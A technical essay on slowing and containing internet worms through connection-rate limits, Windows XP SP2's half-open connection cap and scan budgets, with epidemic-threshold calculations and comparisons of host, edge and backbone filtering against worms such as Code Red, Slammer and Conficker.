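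### From the laboratory to HP's products

HP announced a product called Virus Throttler in early 2004 and shelved it that August. The software worked on Linux and on HP's own version of Unix, but it required changes to the operating system that HP couldn't make to Windows. Tony Redmond, the company's chief technology officer, conceded in IT World Canada's *HP puts choke hold on virus throttling product* that the throttle was "more difficult to sell" because it acts only after an infection. For the same reason, most of the benefit goes to other machines, which is why Williamson had called his idea altruistic. IT World Canada reported that the technology had proved effective on HP's internal network of 247,000 machines, but gave no results and didn't say how many of those machines had run it.

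A few months later HP revived the product, using a network driver to avoid changing Windows. According to TechNewsWorld's *HP Claims Virus Throttler Snuffs Out Worms*, the company had deliberately infected 50 of its own servers and said the throttle didn't interfere with their normal work. The same article quotes an analyst, Ed Moyle, who doubted that HP could reliably tell infected machines from healthy ones and expected worm writers to respond by slowing their connections.

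HP first sold the throttle for servers, although the published user trials had focused on people's everyday use. It was part of a $149 networking package for HP's ProLiant servers, according to CRN's *HP Software Strangles Worms*, and owners of some HP network switches could download it. Kerner's *HP Fights Viruses With Open Source* (2005) reported that a Linux version followed in August 2005. HP had also said it was working on a PC version but gave no release date.

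A worm that has taken over a PC can't disable a throttle that runs on a switch. The switch version, which HP called connection-rate filtering, could send a warning, slow a machine's connections or drop them. In its manual, *Virus Throttling (5300xl Switches Only)*, HP promised only to limit the spread and keep the network working while administrators dealt with the infection. The filter monitored only traffic routed from one part of a network to another, so it could not slow a worm spreading within one part. An HP manual for later switches warns against using the feature with peer-to-peer file sharing, network management scanners, notification services and the older Windows naming protocols. The HP researchers had already identified most of these as unsuitable in 2003.

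## Windows XP Service Pack 2 and the cap on half-open connections

HP sold its throttle mainly for servers and network switches. Microsoft brought a cruder limit to ordinary PCs in August 2004 with Service Pack 2, a large security update for Windows XP.

*Part 2* of Microsoft's guide to the update (Andersen and Abella, 9 August 2004) describes a new limit on how many outgoing TCP connection attempts could be incomplete at the same time. Once a machine reached the limit, Windows queued further attempts, processed them at a fixed rate, and recorded event 4226 in the system log. The limit was meant to slow worms, which often try to connect to many random addresses at once, with most attempts failing.

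The guide doesn't give the limit. A Swedish article on network problems after the update, abc.se's *Nätverksproblem med Windows XP SP2*, puts it at ten, as do several other user guides. Microsoft gave the same number for a later version of Windows in *How to enable the half-open TCP connections limit in Windows Vista* (2009).

### What the cap measures

A connection is half-open from the moment a machine sends a SYN until it gets an answer or gives up. A working server answers within a fraction of a second. A live machine that doesn't run the requested service usually refuses the connection just as quickly. An attempt to reach an unused address stays half-open until a timer runs out.

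Microsoft's *TCP/IP and NBT configuration parameters for Windows XP* gives the default settings for this timer. Windows waits three seconds after the first SYN, then sends up to two more, doubling the wait each time. According to Microsoft's *TcpMaxConnectRetransmissions*, which describes the same setting in Windows 2000, there is also a doubled wait after the last SYN. An unanswered attempt therefore lasts

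3 + 6 + 12 = 21 seconds

Zou and colleagues used the same figure for Code Red. With ten slots, a machine can try 10/21, or 0.48, addresses that don't reply per second, about one every two seconds. The true rate may have been somewhat different, because Microsoft didn't publish the fixed rate at which the queue moved.

The cap would have greatly slowed Code Red, which spread three years before Service Pack 2. Each copy of the worm scanned with 99 threads, so a limit of ten half-open connections would have cut its scanning rate to about a tenth of normal. The doubling time would have risen from 23 minutes to 3.8 hours, and the worm would have taken nearly three days, instead of seven hours, to spread from one machine to half of its victims.

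That calculation assumes that every vulnerable machine had the cap. If only half of them had it, the average scan rate would have fallen to 55% of normal and the doubling time would have been 42 minutes. The real benefit would probably have been even smaller, because the update also made machines harder to infect. A worm's victims would mostly have been machines without the update, and therefore without the cap.

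The update did close one way around the cap. Raw sockets let a program build its own packets, so a worm could have used them to send SYNs that Windows didn't count as connection attempts. Service Pack 2 stopped programs from sending TCP data through raw sockets. Andersen and Abella say this change was meant to hinder denial-of-service attacks and forged sender addresses, but it would have protected the cap too.

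### Counting silence instead of novelty

The virus throttle counts every address that a machine hasn't contacted recently, whether or not it answers, while Microsoft's cap counts only attempts still waiting for an answer. The next table compares the two, assuming that live machines answer in a tenth of a second and that a queued attempt goes out as soon as a slot is free.

| Activity | Cap of ten half-open connections | Virus throttle |
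|---|---|---|
| TCP worm scanning silent addresses | One new address every 2 seconds, indefinitely | One a second until the queue reaches 100, then none |
| TCP worm with a list of live targets | Up to 100 a second | One a second until the queue reaches 100, then none |
| UDP worm such as Slammer | No limit | Blocked almost at once by the UDP version |
| Browser opening connections to 20 new servers | Delay of about 0.1 seconds | Delay of up to about 20 seconds |
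| Program retrying one dead server | Each attempt holds a slot for up to 21 seconds | No delay while the address is in the working set |

The cap disrupted web browsing much less, which may be why Microsoft could turn it on for everyone. But it did nothing against Slammer, which spread over UDP, because UDP has no handshake to leave incomplete. It also barely slowed a worm that already had a list of addresses in use.

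Even a worm that scanned at random could get around part of the limit by abandoning each connection attempt after one second. It would miss few victims, because most live machines answer in well under a second. If an abandoned attempt freed its slot immediately, the worm could try ten unresponsive addresses a second, more than Code Red managed without a cap.

Like the credit limit of Schechter and colleagues, the cap counted a contact against a machine until a reply arrived. Their system raises an alarm after ten failures, whereas Windows freed the slot when the attempt timed out and let the machine keep making connections. The cap could delay an outbreak, but someone still had to notice the infected machines and clean them.

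### Legitimate programs that hit the limit

Andersen and Abella wrote that the cap would have no effect in normal operation, when programs connect to working machines. They warned only that some security tools, such as port scanners, might run more slowly. A trade review, Network Computing's *Microsoft's Windows XP SP2*, also predicted that the TCP changes would make no difference to valid programs.

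The cap slowed port scanners. Checking one port on a block of 254 unresponsive addresses would take about nine minutes with ten slots and the default timer. Without the cap, a scanner could send all 254 attempts at once and finish in 21 seconds. *System Limitations on Accessing Remote TCP/IP Ports*, a help page from the network tool maker 10-Strike, advised users to switch off TCP port checks they didn't need.

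Business software reached the limit too. *Error 4226 in Windows Event Log on XP SP2 Computer*, a Software Toolbox help page, describes a customer who found the event in the log of a new PC whose industrial software connected to 81 devices. If all 81 answered promptly, the queue would clear in about a second. But ten switched-off devices could fill every slot for 21 seconds, and would do so again whenever the software retried them. IBM's *EventID 4226* reports that the limit could affect workstations running ClearCase, its system for managing source code. Paessler's *How do I remove XP SP2's limitation on outgoing TCP connection attempts?* lists the company's network monitor and web server stress tester among the programs at risk.

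Most of the public complaints came from people who shared files. TorrentFreak, a news site about file sharing, said the cap could slow BitTorrent, eMule and peer-to-peer television in certain situations, and LIACS's *Maximum Half-Open TCP Connections* named the BitTorrent program BitComet. If such a program tries the addresses of 100 other users and half don't respond, working through the list takes about 105 seconds with the cap, instead of 21 without it. Transfers already under way continue as before, because an established connection doesn't occupy a slot. The cap should therefore have made downloads slower to start, with less effect on their speed afterwards.

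Users soon looked for ways to remove the limit. SpeedGuide's *Windows XP SP2 tcpip.sys connection limit patch* (2004) first appeared on 18 September, less than six weeks after Microsoft's guide. The patches altered tcpip.sys, the Windows driver that enforced the limit, and a worm with full control of a machine could do the same.

Some of the advice was based on the mistaken belief that the cap set a fixed rate of connection attempts. SpeedGuide and Paessler both described it as ten attempts per second, and SpeedGuide mocked Microsoft for supposedly letting a worm infect ten new machines every second. A program could actually make far more than ten attempts a second if the other machines answered, but only about one every two seconds if they were silent and the program waited for the full timer.

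This legitimate activity also made event 4226 an unreliable sign of infection. Andersen and Abella had described a burst of failed connections as a signal of possible infection, but the log entry recorded only that the machine had reached the limit, not which program was responsible. Microsoft's *Event ID 4226*, a help page for Windows Server 2008 R2, lists the event under network performance and recommends reducing the load on the computer. It mentions an attack only as one possible reason for large fluctuations in activity.

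### Did the cap slow a real worm?

No published study seems to have measured the cap's effect on a real outbreak. The best circumstantial evidence concerns Service Pack 2 as a whole. Conficker, a Windows worm, appeared in November 2008. In *An Analysis of Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points*, Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran (2009) wrote that they had not seen such a dominant scanning worm since Sasser in 2004. Service Pack 2 came out a few months after Sasser spread, so it may have contributed to the relative quiet between the two worms.

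But the cap was only one of many changes in the update. According to Microsoft's *The Cable Guy* (2004), a new firewall dropped incoming traffic unless the machine had requested it or the user had allowed it. By default, the firewall blocked port 445, which Conficker later attacked. The update also rejected most anonymous calls to RPC, the Windows system that lets programs on different machines call one another. Andersen and Abella considered this change particularly useful against worms.

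These changes reduced N while the cap reduced r, so slower outbreaks after 2004 would not show which change was responsible. The firewall may also have made the cap more effective. When a machine drops an unwanted SYN, the attempt keeps occupying one of the sender's slots, whereas a refusal would free the slot at once. As more people installed the update, more of the addresses a worm tried would have given no reply.

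Conficker offered a chance to study the cap separately from the firewall, which didn't stop the worm on machines that shared files or printers. The worm scanned over TCP, partly at random. Porras and colleagues found that it infected nearly every Windows 2000 and XP machine they had put online as bait. In *Conficker/Conflicker/Downadup as seen from the UCSD Network Telescope*, Aben (2009) analysed the San Diego telescope's record of the start of the outbreak. The number of scanning addresses began to climb early on 21 November and peaked that evening at about 115,000 an hour.

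Aben noticed that Conficker usually sent only two SYNs to a silent address, whereas Windows normally sends three. He suspected that the worm used a short timeout. Windows sends the second SYN after three seconds and the third six seconds later, so the worm must have abandoned the attempt between three and nine seconds after starting it. If that freed the slot, a machine with ten slots could have made between 1.1 and 3.3 attempts a second.

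One infected machine in Aben's data was much faster. Windows usually gives each new outgoing connection the next port number in a fixed range, so the port numbers in two recorded packets show roughly how many connections the machine started between them. Over 67 seconds the port numbers advanced by about 2,200, or 33 a second. The telescope covered about one address in 256 and received scans to 12 different addresses in that time. As a rough check, that suggests about 45 attempts a second, give or take 13.

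At 33 attempts a second, each lasting at least three seconds, the machine would have had about 100 half-open connections at a time, so a cap of ten clearly wasn't limiting it. It may have run Windows 2000, or XP without the update, or someone may have patched the driver. The worm could also have removed the limit. Aben doesn't identify the version of Windows or discuss the cap, so this one machine is weak evidence of how well the cap worked on others.

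A larger sample would better show whether most infected machines had a working cap. If they did, scan rates should cluster at or below about three a second, with a separate group of much faster machines. The telescope recorded enough traffic to look for this pattern, but nobody appears to have published the comparison.

### Why Microsoft removed it

Windows Vista initially kept the cap, though accounts of its size differ. TorrentFreak gave a limit of 25 for the Ultimate edition, while Microsoft's 2009 article gives ten for Vista with its first service pack. Microsoft's *Notable Changes in Windows Server 2008 SP2 and Windows Vista SP2* states that the second service pack removed the default limit on half-open outgoing connections. Administrators could restore the old limit of ten by changing a registry setting.

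Microsoft's notice doesn't explain why the cap was removed. According to SpeedGuide, Microsoft said the reason was application compatibility, which fits the complaints about file sharing and business software. On 6 May 2009, less than six months after Conficker began to spread, Microsoft published instructions for restoring the cap. It evidently no longer considered the cap worth having by default, even with a large TCP worm still active.

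## Scan budgets and the epidemic threshold

The virus throttle's ceiling and Microsoft's cap both slow a worm, but neither reduces the number of machines it eventually infects unless someone cleans or disconnects the infected ones.

A limit on the total number of contacts can end an outbreak, because it restricts how many others an infected machine can infect. Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi (2005), in *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms*, proposed giving each machine a budget of M different addresses for a period of weeks. A machine that uses up its budget goes offline until someone has checked it for infection.

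### The branching process

Sellke and colleagues leave time out of their model and sort infected machines into generations. The first infected machines are generation 0, the machines they infect are generation 1, and so on. An infected machine makes at most M scans, and each scan finds a vulnerable machine with probability p = N/2^32. The chance that it infects exactly k others is therefore

P(k) = C(M, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(M − k)

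where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k scans out of M. The average number is the reproduction number, R = Mp. The model keeps p constant, which is reasonable while the worm has infected only a small share of the vulnerable machines.

Mathematicians call this a Galton-Watson branching process, and first used it in the 1870s to study how family names die out. A standard theorem gives the condition for extinction. The outbreak dies out with certainty if R is at most 1, and has some chance of continuing indefinitely if R is larger. The largest safe budget is therefore

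M = 1/p = 2^32/N

The epidemic threshold is 11,930 addresses for Code Red, with N = 360,000 vulnerable machines, and 57,266 for Slammer, with N = 75,000. Sellke and colleagues give 35,791 for Slammer because they assume 120,000 vulnerable machines.

The condition doesn't depend on the scan rate. With a budget of 10,000, Code Red would use up its scans in 28 minutes and Slammer in two and a half seconds, while a worm sending one scan a minute would need a week. For the same N, all three would infect the same number of other hosts on average. A worm can get past the throttle by scanning slowly or pausing for long periods, but neither gives it more scans under a budget.

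The same arithmetic applies to the detectors described earlier, since a detector that blocks a machine after a certain number of scans in effect gives it a budget. Weaver and colleagues point out that if their network device lets through about ten scans, it can contain a worm as long as fewer than one scan in ten finds a victim.

### How large a contained outbreak becomes

An outbreak that is certain to die out may still infect many machines first. One initial case infects R others on average, which infect R² more, and so on. The whole chain adds up to 1 + R + R² + …, or 1/(1 − R). With I0 initial cases, the expected total, including those cases, is

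I0/(1 − R)

The next table applies this to Code Red with ten initial cases. Its last column comes from Sellke and colleagues.

| Budget M | R | Average total infected | Total in 95% of outbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.42 | 17 | At most 27 |
| 7,500 | 0.63 | 27 | At most 50 |
| 10,000 | 0.84 | 62 | At most 150 |

(The paper gives an average of 58 for the last row because it rounds R down to 0.83.)

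The totals vary widely because chance matters so much when few machines are infected. At M = 10,000, a single infected machine has a 43% chance of infecting nobody, but a few early successes can start a long chain. The number of infections a machine causes approximately follows a Poisson distribution, which makes the total I follow a Borel-Tanner distribution:

P(I = k) = (I0/k) × e^(−kR) × (kR)^(k − I0)/(k − I0)!

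for any k from I0 upwards. Its variance is I0 × R/(1 − R)³, so the standard deviation in the last row of the table is about 44. (The paper's formula leaves out the R in the numerator, but its rounding of R nearly cancels the error.) Sellke and colleagues say that the total stays below 360, or 0.1% of the vulnerable machines, with 99% probability. That is cautious, since the formula puts the 99% mark at about 225.

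For comparison, they cite an early warning system built into selected routers, which detected a simulated Code Red at about 108 infections. The response would only start at that point. With a budget of 7,500 scans, the outbreak would usually end with fewer than half that many infections.

A budget just under the threshold is much less useful than a lower one. At M = 11,900, an outbreak that starts with ten infected machines reaches an average total of about 3,900. At R = 1, the model's average total is infinite, even though every outbreak eventually dies out.

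Above the threshold, the damage increases quickly. Omote, Shimoyama and Torii, in *A Combinatorics Proliferation Model to Determine the Timing for Blocking Scanning Malware*, describe an earlier model by Staniford for this case. If the outbreak doesn't die out by chance, the share α of vulnerable machines that it finally infects satisfies

1 − α = e^(−Rα)

A budget of 13,000 scans is only 9% above Code Red's threshold, but it lets the worm infect 16% of vulnerable machines (α), or about 58,000. In a simulation from *Characterizing Internet Worm Infection Structure (2010)*, each infected machine stopped scanning once it had infected two others, but the worm still reached most of the vulnerable machines within 17 hours.

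The expected total is also proportional to the number of initial cases. If an attacker released Code Red from 1,000 machines at once, a budget of 10,000 scans would prevent runaway growth but still allow about 6,200 infections on average.

### The simulations

Sellke and colleagues tested the formulas by simulating Code Red 1,000 times, starting with ten infected machines. Each infected machine made six scans a second and left the simulation after using up its budget of 10,000. The total infections per run closely matched the Borel-Tanner distribution. The worm infected only 55 machines in one run and about 300 in another, but in the larger run fewer than 30 were active at any time because the others had already used up their scans.

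They also simulated Slammer with 120,000 vulnerable machines and the same budget. The worm rarely infected more than ten machines beyond the initial ten. According to the formula, a budget of 5,000 would usually reduce that to four.

These runs show that the formulas describe the model accurately. The runs provide little evidence about real networks, because the simulated worm scanned uniformly at random, every machine had a budget, and removal always worked.

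### How many addresses normal machines contact

A budget of several thousand addresses is practical only if normal machines seldom need that many. Sellke and colleagues checked this with *LBL-CONN-7*, a 30-day record of all TCP connections between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the rest of the internet. The record contained no known worm traffic. They counted how many different outside addresses each of 1,645 machines contacted.

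| Different addresses contacted in 30 days | Machines |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 | 97% |
| More than 1,000 | 6 machines |
| Highest count | About 4,000 |

With a monthly budget of 5,000, none of these machines would have triggered a check. For 97% of them, the budget was more than fifty times what they used.

But the traffic was 12 years old when Sellke and colleagues published their paper. Paxson (1993), in *LBL-CONN-7 Network Traces*, released it when the web was new and peer-to-peer file sharing did not yet exist. Paxson (1994), in *Growth Trends in Wide-Area TCP Connections*, found that the laboratory's connections over many protocols had grown exponentially in three years, while its number of machines grew linearly. He counted connections, which can increase without any new addresses, so this growth might overstate how outdated the budget had become. The record also leaves out UDP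 traffic and contacts within the laboratory.

A monthly budget of 5,000 new addresses allows an average of 167 a day. That may be plenty for someone who uses the same few services, but a file-sharing program could use up the month's budget within days, and a web crawler within minutes.

Sellke and colleagues would let operators adjust the period, which they call the containment cycle, to the machines' normal activity, and they suggest starting with a month. A shorter cycle allows busy machines more contacts per day without raising R, because M stays the same, but it requires more frequent checks. A proxy that contacted 5,000 different addresses every day would need a daily check.

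They also suggest that a router at the edge of a network could enforce one combined budget for all the machines behind it. This seems unsafe if the combined budget is the sum of the individual ones. If 100 machines have a budget of 5,000 addresses each, one infected machine could use the whole combined budget and scan 500,000 addresses, which gives Code Red an R of 42.

### Checks and resets

Sellke and colleagues present their scheme as one that contains a worm without detecting it, but it still depends on finding infections. The counter needs no information about the worm, but each machine must be thoroughly checked for infection before its counter returns to zero. This check happens when a machine reaches its limit, or at the end of the cycle if it doesn't.

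Suppose that it misses the worm with probability f. The machine then gets a new budget and faces another check later. An infected machine makes M/(1 − f) scans on average before a check finds it, so

R = Mp/(1 − f)

For Code Red with M = 10,000, R rises above 1 if checks miss more than 16% of infections. With M = 5,000, they would have to miss more than 58%. An ordinary virus scanner may miss a new worm every time, in which case the budget never ends the outbreak. Reinstalling the machine's software would be more reliable, but also more disruptive after a false alarm.

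The checks at the end of each cycle matter just as much, although they're the part an administrator might be most tempted to skip. At a site the size of the Berkeley laboratory, they would mean checking about 55 machines a day. Without them, a worm could make just under 10,000 scans each month and start again when the counters reset, so the budget would become a rate limit of one scan every 4.3 minutes. Code Red would then double about every 25 days, which is very slow, but R would have no upper bound.

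Cleaning a machine without fixing the flaw leaves it open to reinfection. This hardly changes R early in an outbreak, when nearly all the other vulnerable machines are still uninfected, but a second release of the worm could start the spread again.

### Choosing a budget before knowing the worm

The operator has to set M before the worm appears, so must guess N. A budget of 10,000 keeps R at or below 1 for worms with up to 429,000 potential victims. Halving the budget to 5,000 raises that limit to 859,000.

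Even Code Red's N is uncertain. Sellke and colleagues acknowledge using the number of machines the worm infected, which is a lower bound. If the true N was more than 19% higher, a budget of 10,000 would have failed. Zou and colleagues estimated that the worm had infected 60% of vulnerable servers by the evening of 19 July. If its final share was close to that, N was about 600,000, and a budget of 10,000 would have given an R of 1.4. A budget of 5,000 would still have contained the worm, with an R of 0.7.

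Other flaws may affect far more machines. *An epidemiological model of internet worms with hierarchical dispersal and spatial clustering (2017)* simulates outbreaks among about 2.8 million susceptible machines, and at that density the threshold is only 1,533 addresses. A few of the Berkeley machines might have exceeded it in a normal month.

Local scanning raises p further, because vulnerable machines tend to have addresses near one another. The same simulations found that it could make an infected machine up to several hundred times as likely to find a victim. The worm Sasser sent half of its scans to random addresses, a quarter to addresses sharing its first 8 bits and a quarter to addresses sharing its first 16. Omote and colleagues calculate its chance of success as

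p = ½ × N/2^32 + ¼ × Na/2^24 + ¼ × Nb/2^16

where Na and Nb are the numbers of vulnerable machines in the two local blocks. If Nb is 256, the last term alone is 1 in 1,024. At Code Red's N, the first term would be only 1 in 24,000.

A budget that looks safe for random scanning can fail badly against a worm that scans nearby addresses more often. In the earlier example of a network with 65,536 addresses and 256 vulnerable machines, the threshold is 512 scans for a worm that aims half of its scans at that network. With a budget of 5,000, each infected machine would infect about ten others at first, and the worm would soon take over almost all 256. Those machines would also send about 640,000 scans to the rest of the internet. At Code Red's density, those scans would reach about 54 vulnerable machines, each of which could start the same process on its own network.

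In the 2008 journal version of their paper, Sellke and colleagues deal with such worms by limiting contacts with unused addresses instead of all contacts. Normal machines seldom contact unused addresses, so this budget can be much smaller. If half of the 65,536 addresses in the example were unused, the worm would hit 128 of them for every vulnerable machine it found, and a budget of up to 128 would keep local spread at or below the threshold. This method works only if the operator knows which addresses are unused and the worm cannot avoid them.

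### When most contacts succeed

Inside an organisation, p can be far higher than on the internet. Weaver and colleagues consider an organisation with 65,536 workstations. If all were vulnerable and filled a single /16 block, every scan of that block would find a vulnerable machine. They suggest instead giving the workstations random addresses from a private /8 block, which holds 256 times as many. The same worm would then find a victim with one scan in 256, and the threshold would rise from one contact to 256.

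The table shows how the largest permitted budget shrinks as p rises. The last column gives the largest budget that keeps R at or below one half, so each initial case leads to at most one further infection on average.

| Situation | Chance that a contact infects, p | Largest M with R ≤ 1 | Largest M with R ≤ ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer, N = 75,000 | 1 in 57,266 | 57,266 | 28,633 |
| Code Red, N = 360,000 | 1 in 11,930 | 11,930 | 5,965 |
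| Random scanning, N = 2.8 million | 1 in 1,534 | 1,533 | 766 |
| 256 victims in a /16, half of scans local | 1 in 512 | 512 | 256 |
| Workstations spread over a private /8 | 1 in 256 | 256 | 128 |
| One contact in ten infects | 1 in 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Every second contact infects | 1 in 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Nine contacts in ten infect | 9 in 10 | 1 | None |

Scan budgets work against random scanners because nearly all of an infected machine's contacts fail to infect anything. Normal programs' contacts mostly succeed, so they can do their work with far fewer contacts than a worm needs to spread. This difference disappears as p, the probability that a contact infects, rises. Once p exceeds one half, R stays at or below 1 only if the budget is a single contact, and almost no useful program could work within that limit.

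Even that may allow a long chain. If nine contacts in ten infect, a single initial case leads to an average of ten infected machines, including the first. If every contact infects, R is exactly 1, and because each machine always infects exactly one other, the chain continues until it runs out of machines. This is the one exception to the extinction theorem.

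## Where to place the limits: hosts, network edges or backbone

Calculations based on scan budgets assume that every machine has one. Any limit loses much of its effect if some machines don't have it, as HP's trial with Nimda on 16 machines suggested. Operators can instead limit connections at the edge of a network, where it joins the internet, or in the backbone, the large networks that carry traffic between the others. Neither requires installing anything on individual machines. The location affects both how much a limit slows a worm and who benefits.

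### When only some machines have limits

Suppose that a share q of the vulnerable machines have a limiter that cuts a worm's scan rate from r to ar, where a is between 0 and 1. An outgoing limit doesn't keep infections out, so a random scan is equally likely to infect machines with and without one. A share q of the infected machines is therefore limited, and the average infected machine sends r(1 − q) + arq scans per unit of time. The growth rate becomes

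β × (1 − q + aq)

In *Effectiveness of Rate Control in Slowing Down Worm Epidemics*, Jamil and Chen describe the same situation with two equations, one for each group of machines. If the worm initially infects the same fraction of each group, the equations reduce to the logistic equation with this lower rate.

When the limit is almost total, a is close to 0 and the growth rate falls to about 1 − q times its normal value. With limiters on 80% of machines, the worm still grows at about a fifth of its normal rate, driven almost entirely by the other 20%.

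| Machines with a near-total limit | Growth rate | Code Red doubling time | Slammer doubling time | Slammer's time to infect half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | β | 23 min | 10 s | 2 min 40 s |
| 50% | β/2 | 46 min | 20 s | 5 min |
| 80% | β/5 | 1.9 h | 50 s | 13 min |
| 90% | β/10 | 3.8 h | 1.7 min | 27 min |
| 99% | β/100 | 38 h | 17 min | 4.5 h |

The last few machines to get a limit matter most, because raising coverage from 98% to 99% halves the worm's growth rate, just as raising it from 0% to 50% does.

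Wong and colleagues, in *Dynamic Quarantine of Internet Worms* (2004), found that limits on hosts slow a worm linearly with the number of hosts that have them, while Jamil and Chen write that the outbreak slows exponentially. The two results are compatible because the worm's growth rate falls linearly with the share of hosts that have limits, and the number of machines infected by a given time depends exponentially on that rate. With Jamil and Chen's values for Slammer, an outbreak that starts from one machine reaches about 830 machines in a minute if no hosts have limits, 29 if 50% have them and 4 if 80% do.

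Coverage here means the share of vulnerable machines that have the limit, which may be lower than the share of all machines that have it, as with Microsoft's cap. Limiting fast machines also matters more. Slammer's fastest victim scanned as much as about 1,500 of its slowest, so HP's decision to start by selling its throttle for servers made sense against such a worm.

Partial coverage weakens automatic blocking in the same way. If a fraction q of machines have limits and infect almost no others, while the rest keep scanning until someone cleans them, the reproduction number R falls to about 1 − q times its former value. At 80% coverage, administrators would have to clean the Code Red victims that lack limits within 2.8 hours on average to end the outbreak, compared with 33 minutes if no machines had limits.

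### Who benefits from an outgoing limit

An outgoing limit protects other people's machines. If the owner of one of Code Red's 360,000 victims had installed such a limit, the worm's growth rate would have fallen by less than three parts in a million. That machine would have been just as likely to be infected, and its owner would have had to put up with delays and false alarms. Owners therefore have little reason to install a limit themselves, a problem Microsoft got around by turning its cap on by default.

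Jamil and Chen compared routers that limit only outgoing worm traffic with routers that limit it in both directions. Their example has ten equal networks with 120,000 vulnerable machines in total, and a worm with Slammer's growth rate. They found that limiting both directions was much more effective.

Their equations also show that networks with outgoing limits are hardly better protected than networks without them. Suppose that half of the networks block nearly all outgoing scans. The worm infects half of the machines in those networks in just over three minutes, about as quickly as in the networks without limits. If the same networks also start limiting incoming scans after a minute and a half, the worm needs about ten minutes. By the time the incoming limit starts, each network already has about 38 infected machines out of 12,000, and these go on infecting other machines in the same network.

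Incoming limits are harder to run than outgoing ones because an infected machine's outgoing scans all pass through the same router, while incoming scans arrive from many sources that may each contact the network only a few times. Jamil and Chen therefore assume that an outgoing limit is always on and that an incoming one starts only after the router has detected a worm.

Internet providers had little reason to act against worms. In *Santa Fe city government computers knocked out by worm*, a thread on a network operators' mailing list, one participant said that providers generally treat worms as a capacity planning problem and can't fix their customers' machines. Participants also discussed whether Slammer had filled links at the edge of the internet or in the backbone. If it was mostly at the edge, the congestion hurt customers but had little effect on backbone operators. A provider that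 charged by volume might have earned money from the worm's traffic.

### Limits in the backbone

A limiter in the backbone works without the cooperation of either the sending or the receiving network. If backbone limiters cover a share c of the paths between vulnerable machines, and let almost no scans through on those paths, the worm's growth rate falls to 1 − c times its normal value. Limiters on a share c of all machines would slow the worm by the same amount, but far more organisations would have to act.

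Wong and colleagues reached a similar result with equations and simulations. Limits on hosts or edge routers gave only the linear slowdown, whereas limits on backbone routers worked about as well as limits on every host whose traffic those routers carried. This was still true when administrators patched machines during the outbreak. Wong and colleagues also examined recorded traffic from a campus network and concluded that a limit would have significantly slowed the two worms in the record with minimal impact on legitimate connections.

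Jamil and Chen object that this analysis relied on a star-shaped network, in which all machines connect through one hub. A limiter at the hub covers every path, so it is bound to do well. On the real internet, c depends on how many providers take part.

A per-machine limit is also harder to enforce in the backbone, because a machine's connections to different destinations may pass through different routers. If ten routers each allowed the machine one new contact a second, a worm on it could make ten a second. Each router would also need a working set for every machine whose traffic it carried.

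### Blocking addresses or blocking content

*Internet Quarantine*, by Moore and colleagues, gives an upper bound on what limits in the network could achieve, because it simulates complete blocking instead of delay. The paper compares two methods:

- Address blacklisting drops all traffic from machines on a list of known victims. Routers could already do this in 2003, and nobody has to analyse the worm first. But the list needs constant updates, and a mistaken entry cuts off a healthy machine.
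- Content filtering drops packets that contain a signature, a pattern of bytes typical of the worm. One signature stops every copy, unless the worm changes its code as it spreads. If every copy looked different, content filtering would work no better than a blacklist.

Some sites used a content-filtering feature of Cisco's routers to block Code Red's requests while keeping their web servers open to the public.

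In the simulations, the reaction time covers detecting the infection, telling all participants and activating the block. Moore and colleagues report the 95th percentile of at least 100 runs, so 95% of simulated outbreaks were no larger than the figure given. They argue that a defence designed for the average outbreak would fail regularly. They measure each outbreak after 24 hours, which they consider the minimum time specialists would need to develop and distribute a cure.

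In the first set of simulations, every healthy machine takes part. Content filtering kept a worm like Code Red below 1% of its potential victims if the reaction time was under two hours, compared with 20 minutes for blacklisting. Blacklisting allows less time because it has to react to each new victim before that machine infects another, while a content filter has to react only once, before the outbreak becomes large.

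Moore and colleagues add that any blacklist that takes longer than 20 minutes to react would eventually let the worm infect every vulnerable machine. This seems to be a mistake, because a blacklisted machine can't infect others in their model. The equation for the final infected share α, 1 − α = e^(−Rα), gives 59% for a reaction time of 30 minutes and 94% for an hour.

The faster a worm scans, the less time there is to react. Moore and colleagues found that to keep infections to 10% when a worm makes 100 scans a second, a blacklist would have to react within 3 minutes and a content filter within 18. (The equation suggests closer to 2 minutes for the blacklist.) At 1,000 scans a second, a content filter would have only 2 minutes.

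The same calculation for Slammer gives a blacklist 14 seconds and a content filter about two minutes.

A rate limit could give defenders more time. In *A Hybrid Quarantine Defense*, Porras, Briesemeister and colleagues combined a limit of ten outside contacts per machine in each time step with warnings shared between networks. Each network's gateway warned a few chosen others when it saw signs of a worm, and began filtering once it had received enough warnings. A fast worm can spread before shared warnings take effect, while a rate limit does little against a slow one. In simulations with 1,000 machines in 100 networks, the combination slowed infection substantially more than either method alone.

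### How much of the internet has to take part

Moore and colleagues then dropped the assumption that everyone takes part. They built a map of the internet from a routing table recorded on 19 July 2001, the day of the Code Red outbreak. The table listed 11,582 autonomous systems, which are separately run networks such as those of internet providers and large companies. They placed 338,652 of Code Red's victims in 6,378 of these networks and assumed that traffic took the shortest path.

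In one scenario, randomly selected customer networks filtered worm traffic at their edges. In the other, the providers with the most connections to other networks also filtered the traffic they carried between third parties. The filters used content signatures and started two hours after the first infection.

The next table gives the paper's figures for the share of paths between machines that the providers covered. The last column shows the result of applying the logistic equation to the remaining paths, assuming the worm has infected 1% of vulnerable machines when the filters start.

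| Providers filtering | Paths covered | Estimated infections after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10 largest | 88.3% | 94% |
| 20 largest | 95.0% | 19% |
| 40 largest | 98.2% | 3% |
| 100 largest | 98.9% | 2% |

These estimates agree with the simulations, in which filtering at 20 providers kept the worm to a minority of machines and filtering at 40 kept it below 5%. When filters cover 88% of paths, a worm like Code Red can still infect almost every vulnerable machine within a day.

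Customer networks did worse. When 75% of them filtered their traffic, the worm still infected more than 25% of vulnerable machines. That is roughly the share of machines in networks without filters, so the participants mainly protected themselves. (The paper lists these filters as covering about 75% of paths. Filters that block traffic in both directions should cover about 94%, since only paths between two unfiltered networks stay open.)

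Filtering by the 100 largest providers could hold a worm to 1% of vulnerable machines only if it made no more than about 30 scans a second. At 60 scans a second, the worm infected at least 10% of them, and at 100 the figure was 18%, even with a reaction time of less than a second. When half of the customer networks filtered instead, infections exceeded 1% at rates above 2 scans a second, so these filters could not have contained Code Red.

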